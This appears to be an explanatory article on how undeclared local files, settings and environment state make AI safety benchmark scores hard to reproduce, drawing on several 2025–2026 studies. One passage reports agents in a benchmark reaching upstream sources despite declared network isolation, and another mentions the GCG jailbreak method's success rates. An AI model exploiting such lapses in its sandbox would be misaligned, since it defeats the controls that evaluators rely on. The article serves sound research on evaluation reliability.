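# Hidden local state in AI safety benchmark packages, and how fresh-clone checks catch it

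## What a benchmark package contains and what a fresh-clone check tests

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how an AI model behaves when something could go wrong. Many benchmarks send a chatbot harmful requests and count how often it complies. Others test agents, which are models that use tools and take actions. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) put agents to work in simulated companies and recorded whether they made payments or disclosures that company policy did not permit. A benchmark's developers run it on some models, report the scores in a paper, and usually publish the materials, called the benchmark package, so that other people can test other models or check the scores.

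Publishing a benchmark package often isn't enough to make its score checkable. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, found that only 39% of the 31 safety benchmarks they examined offered code that ran without modification. A fresh-clone check is a way to find the causes. Someone downloads a new copy of the public repository (the online store of the project's files and their history) to a machine with nothing else from the authors on it, follows only the published instructions, and compares the result with the reported one.

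### The parts of a package

A hypothetical package illustrates what there is to check. It tests whether a chatbot complies with 200 harmful requests, and the reported result is 24 harmful answers, or 12%.

| Part | What it is for | In the invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Sends the prompts, collects the answers, scores them | A script that queries the model, and a rule-based scorer that looks for certain patterns in each answer |
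| Data | Supplies the test items | 200 harmful requests, which the code downloads on first use |
| Settings | Fix the choices the code leaves open | The model's name and a length limit for answers |
| Environment description | Names the software the code needs | A list of Python libraries |
| Instructions | Tell a stranger what to run | A page with one command for querying and one for scoring |
| Reference results | Give the checker something to compare with | The model's 200 saved answers and the reported 12% |

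The authors' machine holds three more things. One is a file that corrects 10 of the scorer's labels, which the authors found were wrong when they read the answers by hand. Another is a settings file that chooses the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each request. The third is a cached (locally stored) copy of the dataset, which is older than the version a newcomer would download today. The authors stopped noticing these files months ago and did not conceal them on purpose.

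### From prompt to score

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and modelled each one as a pipeline of five stages, in which every stage works on the output of the stage before it:

score = aggregate(extract and score(infer(model, prompt(dataset))))

The code takes each of the 200 requests from the dataset, inserts it into a template and puts the system prompt in front. It sends the result to the model with inference settings that control the randomness and maximum length of the answer, and sometimes include a stop sequence, a string of characters at which generation ends. The scorer labels each answer harmful or harmless, and the code divides the number of harmful answers by 200.

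Small implementation choices can affect a score more than anything else. In one task that Berriche and colleagues audited, the released code left unreadable answers out of the denominator. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, so it scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions, its score was 0.2%.

Berriche and colleagues tracked nine such settings across the eight benchmarks, 72 in all, and could not reproduce 44 of them from the documentation alone. Whoever produced the original scores must have used some value for each setting. Other users can recover a value that is in the released code, but if it is only on the authors' machine, they will get some other value, perhaps without knowing it.

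### Five things a score depends on

A simple model separates what a release controls from what it doesn't:

score = f(R, D, L, W, e)

- R is the repository: the released code, data, settings and instructions, at one recorded version.
- D is the declared dependencies: the outside software and datasets that the release names as necessary.
- L is the undeclared local state: anything on the machine that affects whether the package runs or what score it gives, but that the release neither contains nor declares. This is hidden local state.
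- W is the outside services: hosted models, download sites, live web pages.
- e is random variation, most of it from the model's sampling of its answers.

The correction file, the settings file and the cached dataset in the invented package all belong to L.

A fresh-clone check holds R and D at their stated versions and empties L. The clean machine still has a processor and an operating system, and the checker has to supply an access key to query a hosted model, but the machine must not contain any of the authors' local state. The check does not freeze W, which depends on the condition of outside services that day, and it does not remove e. A different score therefore doesn't prove that L was the cause, since the hosted model may have changed or the sampling may have come out differently. A matching score is good evidence, but not proof, that the package doesn't depend on L, because two errors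 can cancel and some piece of L may affect code that the check never ran.

A checker can narrow down the possible causes of a mismatch with a replay, which runs saved scripts or scores saved answers again without new model answers. A rerun queries the model afresh. Suppose a checker replays the invented package. The answers are fixed and a rule-based scorer involves no chance, so once the software is installed, W and e drop out. Without the correction file, the count could be anywhere from 14 to 34, or 7% to 17%, depending on which way the ten corrections went, and the checker would know that the problem was in the scoring. Only a rerun could expose the missing system prompt, because a replay sends no prompt. If the package used a hosted model as its scorer, as many do, W and e would return even in a replay.

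### Fixing the repository and its dependencies

A checker needs a way to keep R and D fixed. Most projects keep their files in Git, a program that records versions. Git's glossary defines a commit as a single point in a project's history. Each commit has an identifier, usually 40 hexadecimal characters, called a hash. Git computes it from the commit's contents, so different contents give a different hash. A checker therefore needs the commit's identifier rather than a branch name such as "main", which moves forward whenever the authors add work.

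In Git, a working tree (the project files on someone's disk) is "clean" if it matches the current commit and "dirty" if it contains uncommitted changes. Authors who computed their score from a dirty tree reported a score for code that no commit contains. But a clean working tree guarantees much less than a clean environment, because Git doesn't check files outside the tree, such as libraries installed elsewhere on the machine.

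A pin specifies the exact version of a software library to install. pip's *Repeatable Installs*, part of the manual for Python's standard installer, gives the form "SomePackage == 1.2.3". The libraries a benchmark uses directly bring in other libraries, which need pins too. Even if every library is pinned, the download site could change a file without changing its version number. Checking each file's hash detects such changes.

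A lockfile does all this in one generated file. Python has had a standard lockfile format since March 2025. *PEP 751* (Cannon, 2024) proposed it when at least five tools already had their own solutions. The file lists direct and indirect dependencies, with hashes, so the installer does not have to choose versions. If a dependency comes directly from a repository, the file must give the commit. It may also record the branch the user requested, but the installer must not use it.

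An unpinned dependency belongs to W in practice, even if the release declares it, because the check installs whichever version the download site offers that day.

A container image covers more than a lockfile does. Docker's *What is an image?* describes an image as a package of all the files, binaries, libraries and configurations needed to run a container, which is an isolated process. Nobody can modify an image after creating it, so two people who start from the same image start from the same file system. The image does not include hosted models or websites. If someone saves an image from a container they adjusted by hand, the image keeps the adjustments but may not include a record of what they were.

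### Two kinds of drift

Drift is the growing gap between what is documented in a release and what a person needs to reproduce its results. It has two sources.

The authors' machine can come to differ from the setup described in the repository through ordinary work. A library is missing, someone installs it by hand, the experiment runs, and nobody updates the instructions. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured a very similar problem in AI agents that set up software projects. In one variant of the system, the agent repaired failures inside a live container but did not write the repairs back into the setup script. With that variant, 66.7% of setups passed their checks in the live container, but only 37.0% passed when the script ran again in a clean one. The full system, which wrote repairs back, reached 96.3% both times. Li and colleagues note that live repair can leave behind environment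 variables, changed directories, cached packages, and commands that were run once and never recorded. The agents worked on one setup at a time, so a research group that has used the same server for a year has presumably accumulated more of these unrecorded changes.

Builders of automated systems have learned not to trust test results from a machine that has been used for debugging. *FACET* (2026) describes a system that generates tasks for command-line agents. The system accepts a task only if its reference solution passes in a clean environment, and a pass in the container used for debugging does not count.

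Even if the authors' machine matched the repository exactly at publication, things outside the repository can change later and affect the results. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, lists website updates and changes to the datasets or system images among the things that could shift its scores after release. To address this, each release has a manifest that pins all of these parts. Corrections are published in a new manifest, the old one stays unchanged, and only scores from the same release are treated as comparable.

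A check on publication day can catch differences between the authors' machine and the repository, but catching later changes outside the package requires repeated checks. The cached dataset in the invented package involves both problems, because the public dataset changed and the cache kept the authors from noticing.

### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure stops the run with an error, for example because a file is missing or a library won't load. It wastes time, but nobody mistakes it for a result. In a silent failure, the run finishes and prints a score, but that score doesn't measure the same thing as the reported one.

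Berriche and colleagues found that the SecEval benchmark limited answers to five tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the service hosting GPT-5.4 accepted no limit below 16, so every request failed. The scorer then searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few by accident, and reported a score of 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16, the model scored 81.4%.

A score of 0.3% on a knowledge test looks wrong, but on a safety test the same fault can make the model look safer, so silent failures matter more there. An error message contains no instructions for making a weapon, so a scorer that counts harmful answers records it as harmless. If half of the 200 requests in the invented package failed this way, and the harmful answers were spread evenly, the count would fall from 24 to about 12, and the reported rate from 12% to about 6%.

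Zhao and Lin's design guards against this. Their safety score is one minus the share of suspicious tasks in which the agent did harm, so an agent that never acted would score a perfect 1. But every suspicious task has a legitimate twin in which doing nothing counts as failure, so the completion score would immediately expose that agent. A benchmark made only of harmful requests has no legitimate tasks to reveal the problem.

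A few lines of error handling often determine whether a fault is obvious or goes unnoticed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote the prompt for a grading model. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder, which made the grader's output unreadable, and the code that read the output silently filled in a score of 3 for everything. Because the human scores clustered nearer to 3 than the original grader's did, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt. Only a human audit caught the fault. Another rewrite changed the format of correct answers and crashed the scoring script. The run then either halted or recorded a pass rate of 0%, depending on how the surrounding code handled crashes.

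A package that runs may therefore still not reproduce the paper's results. The paper for another benchmark, CyberMetric, specifies random sampling, but its released script in effect always picks the model's most likely next token. Berriche and colleagues found a gap of 40 percentage points between the two methods for one model. The script runs without errors, so the problem can be found only by comparing its score with the reported one or its settings with those in the paper. Chu and colleagues also warn that when researchers patch a broken package in different ways, their setups may diverge in ways that are "difficult to detect".

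### Reproduction, replication and other names

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body that awards badges to papers whose materials pass review, distinguishes rerunning the authors' code from building the test anew. In ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, a result is reproducible if an independent group can obtain it with the authors' own materials, and replicable if the group can obtain it with materials developed completely independently. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two words, so "replicated" on a badge issued before mid-May 2020 means what "reproduced" means now.

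A fresh-clone check by an outsider tests reproducibility. Someone who wrote 200 new harmful requests and a new scorer would be attempting a replication, which could show whether the finding holds more widely but not whether the original package works. ACM uses the term "repeatability" for authors repeating their own computation.

Similar checks go by other names in the literature, and they don't all test the same thing. *BootstrapAgent* (2026) and Li and colleagues use "clean replay" to mean that a setup script works from a fresh container, which doesn't have to involve a benchmark score. *Scientist World* (2026) has an AI "packager" meant to make a repository reproducible from a fresh clone, but it only inspects paths and tests whether download links respond. It never downloads the data or runs heavy computation, so it would miss most silent failures.

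Zhao and Lin report a "clean-environment reproduction" that went further. An AI agent that had taken no part in building the benchmark reproduced 108 reference runs and two tables of results, but only after it received a bundle of prerequisites missing from the package. Zhao and Lin repaired the package and class the exercise as author-side evidence, because nobody outside the project had yet been able to try the reproduction.

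## How often published safety benchmarks fail to run as released

Chu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They tried to run every benchmark they could find on three safety topics, and half of the packages that contained any code ran without changes. Their headline figure of 39% is lower because it also counts benchmarks that came without code.

The three topics were jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards), prompt injection (text slipped into a query to redirect the model) and hallucination (false statements that sound correct). The search covered papers from 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT launched, to 1 November 2024. The researchers found 39 candidates and kept 31 after removing surveys, irrelevant papers and papers that only used someone else's benchmark. Of the 31, 27 (87%) had a public repository, compared with 44% of a comparison group of 382 other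 papers on the same topics.

### What the testers did

Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, worked separately. Each cloned the repositories onto an Ubuntu server with four A100 GPUs, followed the instructions, and ran the example scripts with the recommended settings. They logged every change they had to make beyond those in the instructions. If a package still didn't work after four hours of setup and debugging, they classed it as not runnable. When their outcomes differed, the better one counted. The manual evaluation took more than 220 person-hours.

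This is close to a fresh-clone check, but it stops earlier. The testers required an example script to finish but did not compare its score with the one in the paper, so a package in which every request failed silently, as in the SecEval case, could have counted as running. They also didn't use containers to standardise the setup, so a library already on the server could in principle have supplied a dependency that a release had left out. Both choices make the packages look better than a full check would, as does keeping the better of two attempts by people who know the field.

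### What 39% is a percentage of

Chu and colleagues write in their abstract that 39% of repositories are ready to use, but their results by topic show that this is a percentage of papers. Code ran unmodified for 50% of the 6 prompt-injection papers, 33% of the 12 jailbreak papers and 38% of the 13 hallucination papers, which makes 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 papers. Twelve is 39% of the 31 papers but 44% of the 27 repositories. The remaining counts can be calculated from the paper's other rates in the same way.

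| Outcome | Papers | Share of 31 papers | Share of 27 repositories | Share of 24 packages with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran unmodified | 12 | 39% | 44% | 50% |
| Ran after changes | 9 | 29% | 33% | 37.5% |
| Never ran | 3 | 10% | 11% | 12.5% |
| Repository without code | 3 | 10% | 11% | |
| No usable repository | 4 | 13% | | |

Of the 31 papers, 12 (39%) had code that ran without modification. Of the other 19 (61%), nine had code that ran after the testers changed it, three had packages that neither tester could get to run, and seven had no code to modify. The 61% is therefore not the share of safety benchmarks that need modification. In all, 21 papers (68%) had code that ran, with or without changes.

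Someone who picks a benchmark from the literature can expect it to run straight away about 39% of the time, or about 50% of the time if they already have the code. Both figures are imprecise. If the 24 packages with code were a random sample of all such packages, the 95% confidence interval around 50% would run from about 31% to 69%.

The choice of denominator also changes which topic looks best. Prompt injection leads as a share of all papers, but among packages with code, hallucination leads with 5 of 9, ahead of prompt injection with 3 of 6 and jailbreaks with 4 of 9. There are too few packages for either ranking to mean much.

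The installation guides were worse than the code. Chu and colleagues report that 16% were flawless, which again works out as a share of all 31 papers, or five guides. Four more worked but left out version numbers, 14 had faults, and one package had no useful guide. Only nine packages had a working guide, but 12 had code that ran unmodified, so in at least three cases the testers must have used their own knowledge to make up for a bad guide. A fresh-clone check doesn't allow that, so on these figures at most nine of the 24 packages could have passed one.

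The packages that did run took about two hours on average from the start of setup to a finished example. Chu and colleagues surveyed 42 researchers with experience in the field, and 32 said they typically spend less than two hours finding out whether a repository is usable. Some of the nine packages that ran after changes would presumably seem broken to most people who tried them.

### One library, several repairs

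The most common faults were mismatched library versions and hardcoded paths, which are file locations written into the code that exist only on the developer's machine. All three packages that never ran failed during setup, not because their examples took too long.

Chu and colleagues found that 21 of the 27 repositories used the OpenAI Python library, which programs use to send requests to OpenAI's models. From 6 November 2023, about halfway through the study period, the ordinary install command fetched version 1.x instead of 0.28. Microsoft's *Migrating to the OpenAI Python API library 1.x* describes the update as a breaking change and lists dozens of renamed calls. Code that used the old names stopped working unless the package pinned the old version.

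Six of the 21 repositories had dependency faults of this kind. Four used the old calls without specifying a library version, so a new user would install the new version and get an error. Two mixed old and new calls, so no single version of the library could run all their code.

These faults probably arose at different times. A package with only old calls could have worked for anyone until November 2023 and then broken without any change to its code. A package with mixed calls could never have run in full from one clean installation, so its developers must have switched versions by hand or never run all of the code together. The overall results don't separate faults present at publication from later ones. The finding that half ran unmodified describes packages from 2022 to 2024 on the day someone tested them, and some of the others may have worked when they were new.

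A user on OpenAI's developer forum quoted the library's error message for this situation in the post *Getting API error while running a project. details mentioned*. The remedies it lists are converting the code to the new version with an automatic tool and installing version 0.28. When the two testers ran into the problem, one followed OpenAI's migration guide and rewrote the calls. The other wrote wrappers that let the old calls work with the new library, or altered the library's internals directly. Both got the code to run, but they changed the benchmark in ways that the release does not document.

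Two repairs that both run can still produce different scores. Microsoft lists automatic retries after an error among the new features of version 1.x. Suppose again that the invented package counts failed requests as harmless answers, and that on a busy day the service rejects 50 of the 200 requests at the first attempt. A tester who rewrote the code for the new library gets those 50 answers on a later attempt and finds 24 harmful answers among the 200, or 12%. A tester who installed version 0.28 never gets those 50 answers and, if the harmful ones are spread evenly, finds only 18, or 9%.

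The new version also renamed the error for an invalid request, so anyone updating code that handles this error has to decide what to catch instead. A tester who catches every error may hide failures that used to stop the run. A wrapper can also change the text that reaches the model. OpenAI's *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?* warns that a single extra space or newline can change the output, as can a mismatch in settings such as the maximum length.

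Chu and colleagues cite a user's report that two versions of the library gave significantly different responses to the same prompt with the same random seed. They did not measure how much their two repairs changed any benchmark's score, so the case shows that there is a risk but not how large it is.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) gives some idea of how much repairing a package could change its results. It covers small differences in how researchers implement GCG, an attack that automatically searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GCG's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across configurations that all seemed reasonable. Incorrect handling of whitespace, which is mostly invisible in the output, could reduce the success rate by 28%. These differences did not come from repairing a broken package,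 but a repair can easily introduce similar ones.

Rankings can change as well as scores. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports experiments in which changing the number of responses an attack could collect could reverse the order of the attacks. A tester who lowered that number to make a slow script finish could change which attack looks most dangerous.

For the four packages that used only old calls, installing version 0.28 is probably the best repair, since it leaves the benchmark's code unchanged and comes closest to the original setup. The two packages with mixed calls need code changes regardless. The tester should publish those changes with the score, because otherwise readers can't tell whether two papers that name the same benchmark ran the same test.

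The checklist that Chu and colleagues give to benchmark developers deals mostly with faults like these:

- Pin every critical library, above all the ones that send requests to models.
- Include a small example that works with those versions and finishes in a reasonable time.
- State the Python version and give installation steps one by one, without absolute paths.
- Describe the expected data format and any preprocessing, and supply sample data.
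- Put warnings in repositories that contain harmful material.
- Check from time to time that the package still works, and consider using a container. Only one of the packages they tested offered one.

A developer who followed the list would avoid most of the loud failures in the study. Silent failures could still go undetected, because the list doesn't include the example's expected score or answers.

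### Why the faults persist

Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement over the two years of papers they studied, and they blame incentives. Peer review and citation counts favor new and influential benchmarks, and neither involves checking the code. The people who lose days to a broken package are often early-career researchers, who have little influence on what the field rewards. Benchmarks are also hard to maintain when funding is short-term, authors move on to other projects, and the libraries keep changing.

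Their citation data support part of this. They ran two automated tools on the code, including Pylint, which scores each package for errors and style. No measure of coding standards correlated significantly with citations. Prominent authors got more citations, but their code was not measurably better.

Papers with runnable code had significantly more citations per day than papers without accessible code. On its face, this counts against the incentive explanation, since a developer who wants citations would have a good reason to make the package work.

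The comparison is weaker than it sounds, though, because it sets papers with working code against papers with no code, and by the counts above there were only seven of the latter. Packages that needed changes did not differ significantly in citations from papers without code or from packages that ran unmodified. So there is no good evidence that developers lose citations by publishing a package that strangers have to repair, which is the behaviour the incentive explanation is about. With groups this small, a real penalty could have gone undetected.

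The correlation also doesn't show that working code brings citations. A large, well-known group may be cited for its name and also have more people to test a release. Popular packages also get more bug reports, which give their developers a chance to fix the problems.

The survey suggests that users expect little of a benchmark's code. Of the 42 respondents, 36 chose code that runs after some debugging as the minimum quality they expect from a benchmark's repository. Twenty said that better code makes them more willing to cite a paper, and 14 said that it makes no difference.

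### The same faults in software-engineering research

Chu and colleagues studied three topics and list agent safety among the areas where their findings still need testing. But researchers who use language models for software engineering have similar trouble, so the problem is probably not limited to jailbreaks or hallucination.

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, compared their results with the published ones, which Chu's testers did not do. Of the five studies they could run, they reproduced two only partly and could not reproduce the other three.

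Those five came from an initial set of 85 papers from two leading conferences in 2024. Sixty-nine of the papers used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed at first inspection to come with complete, executable materials. Closer examination ruled out 13. The paper uses the phrase "fit for reproduction" for both the 18 and the remaining five, which makes it easy to quote the wrong denominator. Five is 28% of the 18 and 7% of the 69.

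The result of zero out of five applies only to the studies that the team ran. Most of the other 64 dropped out before being run because their materials were missing or incomplete, so saying that none of 69 studies could be reproduced would wrongly imply that the team had tried them all and got different numbers.

Angermeir and colleagues put each study in a container and repeated it up to 30 times, or until the cost reached $500, without asking the original researchers for help. They considered a published value likely to be reproducible if it fell inside a 95% interval calculated from their own runs. One study, on translating Python programs into other languages, had reported a success rate of 79.9%, but fifteen new runs gave an interval of 45.6% to 55.3%. The original paper named GPT-4 but not the version, so the team had to choose one, and nobody can say how much of the gap comes from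 that choice.

Even the partial successes need some caution. In one, a study of whether GPT-3.5 can detect vulnerabilities in code, one measure ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs of the same configuration. Only a published value that was far off would have fallen outside such a wide range.

Of the 18 papers that had looked complete, six lacked necessary files, six had problems with library versions, five had general coding faults such as hardcoded paths, and five depended on models that OpenAI had since withdrawn. Angermeir and colleagues describe the withdrawal of models as the only cause of failure specific to commercial language models. About a year after the conferences, half of the papers to which reviewers had given ACM's "Reusable" badge, which requires complete and working materials, did not meet its requirements.

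In a larger survey, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) inspected 640 papers and their materials for visible faults, without running the code. They found none in 13.3% of the papers. In 35.5%, the code was missing, inaccessible or incomplete, and 32.2% did not identify the version of a dataset, model or library. Inspection can't show whether a package with no visible fault would run, so these rates are not directly comparable with the 50% for safety benchmarks.

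The share of papers with faults in their code fell from 44% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Missing version information became more common, rising from none of the seven papers from 2020 to 41% of the 169 from 2025. Part of the change may come from how the papers were selected, since the recent ones are mostly from three top conferences and the earlier ones are more mixed. If the trend is real, more researchers now release complete code, but more of them also leave out the version information someone else would need to run it a year later.

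## Files, paths and settings that exist only on the author's machine

A package can fail on someone else's machine on the day its authors publish it, before any library or website has changed. In *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) tried to run 100 packages from a leading conference, and several failed even though the testers followed the instructions carefully. They attribute these failures to hidden local state, which they call "configuration leakage".

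Whether the failure causes an error or goes unnoticed depends mostly on whether the code has a fallback, a way to continue when something is missing. Programmers usually add fallbacks so that people without some optional file can still use the program.

### Files that never reached the public repository

Git publishes only what someone adds, commits and pushes (uploads). A new file is "untracked" until someone adds it, and Git normally lists untracked files as a reminder. But most projects have ignore rules that keep certain files off that list. Many ignore a whole data or results folder because the files are large or change with every run. If the correction file from the invented package is in an ignored folder, Git reports a clean working tree and doesn't warn the authors that the release lacks the file.

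Git's ignore rules can also be local. According to Git's manual, they can come from a .gitignore file, which is usually part of the release, but also from a file inside the local copy's .git folder or from the user's personal settings. A clone doesn't include the last two, so an outsider may be unable to tell that a rule excluded a file.

Suppose the invented package's scoring script applies the corrections if it finds the file and otherwise runs without them. The uncorrected scorer labels 20 of the 200 saved answers harmful. The file changes seven labels from harmless to harmful and three from harmful to harmless, which gives the reported 24. A replay from a fresh clone finishes normally and prints 20, or 10%.

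Releasing the file would fix the replay but not a rerun, because the corrections apply to ten specific answers and a rerun produces new ones. The authors also need to fix the scorer's rules, or explain how they checked its labels so that others can check the labels on new answers.

An author can find such files by running `git clean -ndx` at the top of the project, which lists untracked files and folders, including ignored ones. The `n` makes it a dry run. Without it, the command could delete the only copy of the correction file. Once someone commits a file, the ignore rules no longer affect it. The scoring script should also stop if the file is missing.

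Only a clone from the public address can reveal that the author committed work but never pushed it, since cleaning up the author's copy won't show this. Muttakin and colleagues quote a user who suspected unpushed commits after one package wouldn't run as published.

Files also go missing from releases that don't use Git. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) lists the failures the coding agent Codex encountered when it reran published social science analyses. One set of materials lacked the data file "Coding Stories 2.csv". Another lacked only an empty "outputs" folder, and the script failed when it tried to save its results there. Git can easily cause the same fault because it doesn't track empty folders.

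### Paths and the current directory

An absolute path gives a file's full location, such as /home/maria/bench/data/requests.json. Developers often add one during a quick test and leave it in because it keeps working on their machine. On another machine, it normally causes a missing-file error, which is easy to notice and fix.

A checker may see other errors before a path fault, though. In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026) reran 443 notebooks published with biomedical papers. In an earlier test of the same notebooks, 243 had failed during installation and 26 had stopped at a missing file. When they rebuilt the software environments in containers, far fewer notebooks failed at installation and 93 stopped at a missing file. Many of those 93 presumably had the path fault in the earlier test too, but failed before reaching it.

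Absolute paths are harder to detect on the author's own machine because code in a new clone can still read data from the old folder. The test then passes even if the new clone contains no data. To catch these paths, the author needs to run the clone on a different machine or in a container with no access to the old folder.

Relative paths start from the current directory, usually the folder where the user typed the command. A script that looks for "settings.json" may find it when run from the project's main folder but not when run from a subfolder. If the script then falls back on default settings, the user sees no error.

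Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made evaluations, lets users choose where it stores datasets but rejects relative paths. Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* (2026) explains that the location of a relative path would depend on where the evaluation was started. The user gets an error instead of unknowingly creating a second copy of the data. Code can also avoid the problem by locating files relative to the script, or by taking the data folder as a command-line option.

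### Environment variables and .env files

An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. People often keep these values in a text file called .env so they don't have to enter their access keys each time. Inspect Evals is built on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) evaluation framework, which loads this file automatically. According to UK AISI's *Options*, a .env file can set any command-line option, including the model, the temperature (which controls randomness), the number of test items and the system prompt. Generality Labs recommends the file to people who don't want to type the model's name for every run.

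According to UK AISI's *Task Configuration*, a value in .env overrides the one in the evaluation's code, a variable set in the shell (the command window) overrides .env, and an option typed in the command overrides them all. So if the released code sets the temperature to 0.5 and the authors' .env sets it to 0, their reported score comes from a temperature of 0, but a fresh clone runs at 0.5 without any error.

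UK AISI warns users never to commit a .env file, because it nearly always contains secret keys or machine-specific paths. It suggests publishing a .env.example file that lists the required variables, perhaps without their values. Leaving out the values works for keys, since every user has their own, but anyone rerunning the benchmark needs the original temperature setting. It is probably safest to keep only secrets in .env and publish everything that can affect the score, either in a committed settings file or as options in the exact command.

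The unreleased settings file in the invented package could easily be a .env file. Suppose it contains a system prompt that tells the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the code sends no system prompt if it doesn't find one. With the prompt, the uncorrected scorer would count about 20 harmful answers in a rerun, as in the replay. Without it, the model would comply more often, and the scorer would count 30 harmful answers to the 200 requests, or 15%. The run would still finish with an answer to every request, and nothing in the output would point to a missing file. If leaving out the prompt had added only four harmful answers to the 20, the rerun would have printed 24, the same as the reported number, even with both files missing.

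A fresh clone can also pick up an old .env file. If Inspect finds none in the current folder, it searches the folders above, so a clone placed inside the author's old project folder may use that project's settings. Inspect Flow, a tool for configuring Inspect runs, also searches upward for settings files named _flow.py and merges them automatically, according to Meridian Labs' *Defaults, Inheritance and Overrides*. Another evaluation library, DeepEval, loads .env files too, but DeepEval's *Environment Variables* recommends switching this off for automated testing.

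Local settings can change which tests a project runs on its own code. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* says that the library's test suite loads a local .env file, which can turn groups of tests on or off. By default, tests that download datasets are on and slow tests, such as container builds, are off. A contributor who has switched off the download tests may see every test pass while a colleague with the same commit sees a failure. A report that all tests passed is therefore weak evidence unless it lists the tests that were skipped.

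### A declared setting that did not apply

The settings in a released benchmark can differ from those used in its runs. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, found this in their own benchmark, in which agents repair or complete scientific software. In the repository's task files, they had declared that the agents' containers were cut off from the network, but 19 staging scripts, which prepared the tasks for a run, had changed the agents' network setting to public.

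The researchers discovered this later from the records of the agents' actions, which showed 455 commands directed at upstream sources (the original projects' own sites) across 5,314 trials. They confirmed that 21 fetches succeeded, and 13 of those were scored as solved. Those 13 are about 0.2% of the trials, so the confirmed cases can't have moved the overall success rate much. But Geng and colleagues no longer treat that campaign as evidence from a controlled experiment, and they warn that they chose their set of hard tasks before the isolation was complete.

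Anyone who ran the task files without the staging scripts would have run a different test from the original without getting an error. Reading the files more carefully wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they were unambiguous but incorrect. The researchers gave the running containers a list of permitted connections and voided the trials with confirmed fetches. A checker can try to open a forbidden connection from inside the container and confirm that it fails. A benchmark should also save the settings in effect during the run alongside the score.

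### Code installed in editable mode

Developers usually install their own Python project in "editable" mode, in which Python loads the code straight from the project folder, so they can change a line and run it without reinstalling. An ordinary installation copies files from a built package, called a wheel, which may lack data files that are in the project folder.

Suppose the invented package's scorer reads its patterns from patterns.json, which the authors forgot to include in the wheel. The scorer works for them because Python can still find the file in their project folder. Someone who installs the wheel gets a missing-file error or, if the scorer treats a missing file as an empty list, a harmful-answer rate of 0%.

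setuptools' *Development Mode (a.k.a. “Editable Installs”)*, from the manual of a common Python packaging tool, warns that editable mode may expose files that a regular installation would lack. Developers may never see a warning when it matters. The tool's source code, in setuptools' *editable wheel*, contains a message that the options for including data files "may have no effect" in the default editable mode, next to a programmer's comment that pip hides the warning from users.

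A fresh clone may not catch this fault, because the clone contains patterns.json. If the instructions call for an editable installation, the check will pass. A project that also offers a wheel needs a separate test that builds the wheel, installs it in a clean environment and runs it from outside the project folder. Inside that folder, Python may load the local code instead of the installed copy. setuptools also has a "strict" editable mode, which behaves more like a regular installation.

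A package can also depend on the author's local copies of other people's libraries. In one package that Muttakin and colleagues tested, the requirements list had more than 100 entries, including paths on the author's machine and libraries built from source, and looked like a record of everything the author had installed. The testers installed the environment by substituting official releases and resolving version conflicts. That was reasonable, but if an author has edited a library locally, the official release will lack the edits and may give a different score.

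### Notebooks and sessions that stay open

A Jupyter notebook is made of blocks of code, called cells, which the user can run in any order. Variables stay in memory between runs. *Plainbook* (2026) points out that deleting a cell doesn't undo its effects, so a notebook can depend on code that it no longer contains.

*FlowBook* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with air-quality data. One cell multiplies the sensor readings by a calibration factor of 1.8 and stores the result under the same name. A scientist changes the factor to 1.85 and reruns the cell. A reading of 20 should now be 37, but the cell multiplies the already calibrated value of 36 and gets 66.6. The notebook then shows the factor 1.85 above a plot that this code could not produce if run once from top to bottom.

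A clean run of that notebook would finish but draw a different plot, while a notebook that uses a variable defined only in a deleted cell would stop with an error. Samuel and colleagues found undefined variables in some of the notebooks they reran, and inferred that some had never been executable. That may be true, but a notebook that worked in its author's session and later lost a cell would give the same error.

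To measure how common the hazard is, Freund and colleagues examined 61 notebooks from competitions on the data science site Kaggle. They flagged 203 of the 999 cells. For at least 126 of these (62%), rerunning cells in the wrong circumstances changed visible output. This measures how often a notebook could go wrong, not how often its published output was wrong. A study of 1.4 million notebooks on GitHub provides more direct evidence. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) reports that that study's researchers later raised the share they could reproduce from 4.90% to 15.04% by trying different cell orders.

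The simplest remedy is to restart the notebook, run it from top to bottom and save that version. Jupyter numbers the cells as it runs them, so numbers out of sequence in a published notebook are a warning sign. Plainbook always runs cells in order. FlowBook lets users run them in any order but blocks a cell from overwriting data that it or an earlier cell has read. An ordinary script is usually safer than a notebook for computing a benchmark's final score.

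Other interactive programs have the same weakness. One of the social science analyses that Codex reran failed because the script never loaded a library it used. The researcher may have loaded it earlier in the session.

### Leftover outputs

Querying a model costs money, so many scripts save each answer and skip requests that already have one. If a run crashes after 150 of 200 requests, the next run sends only the remaining 50.

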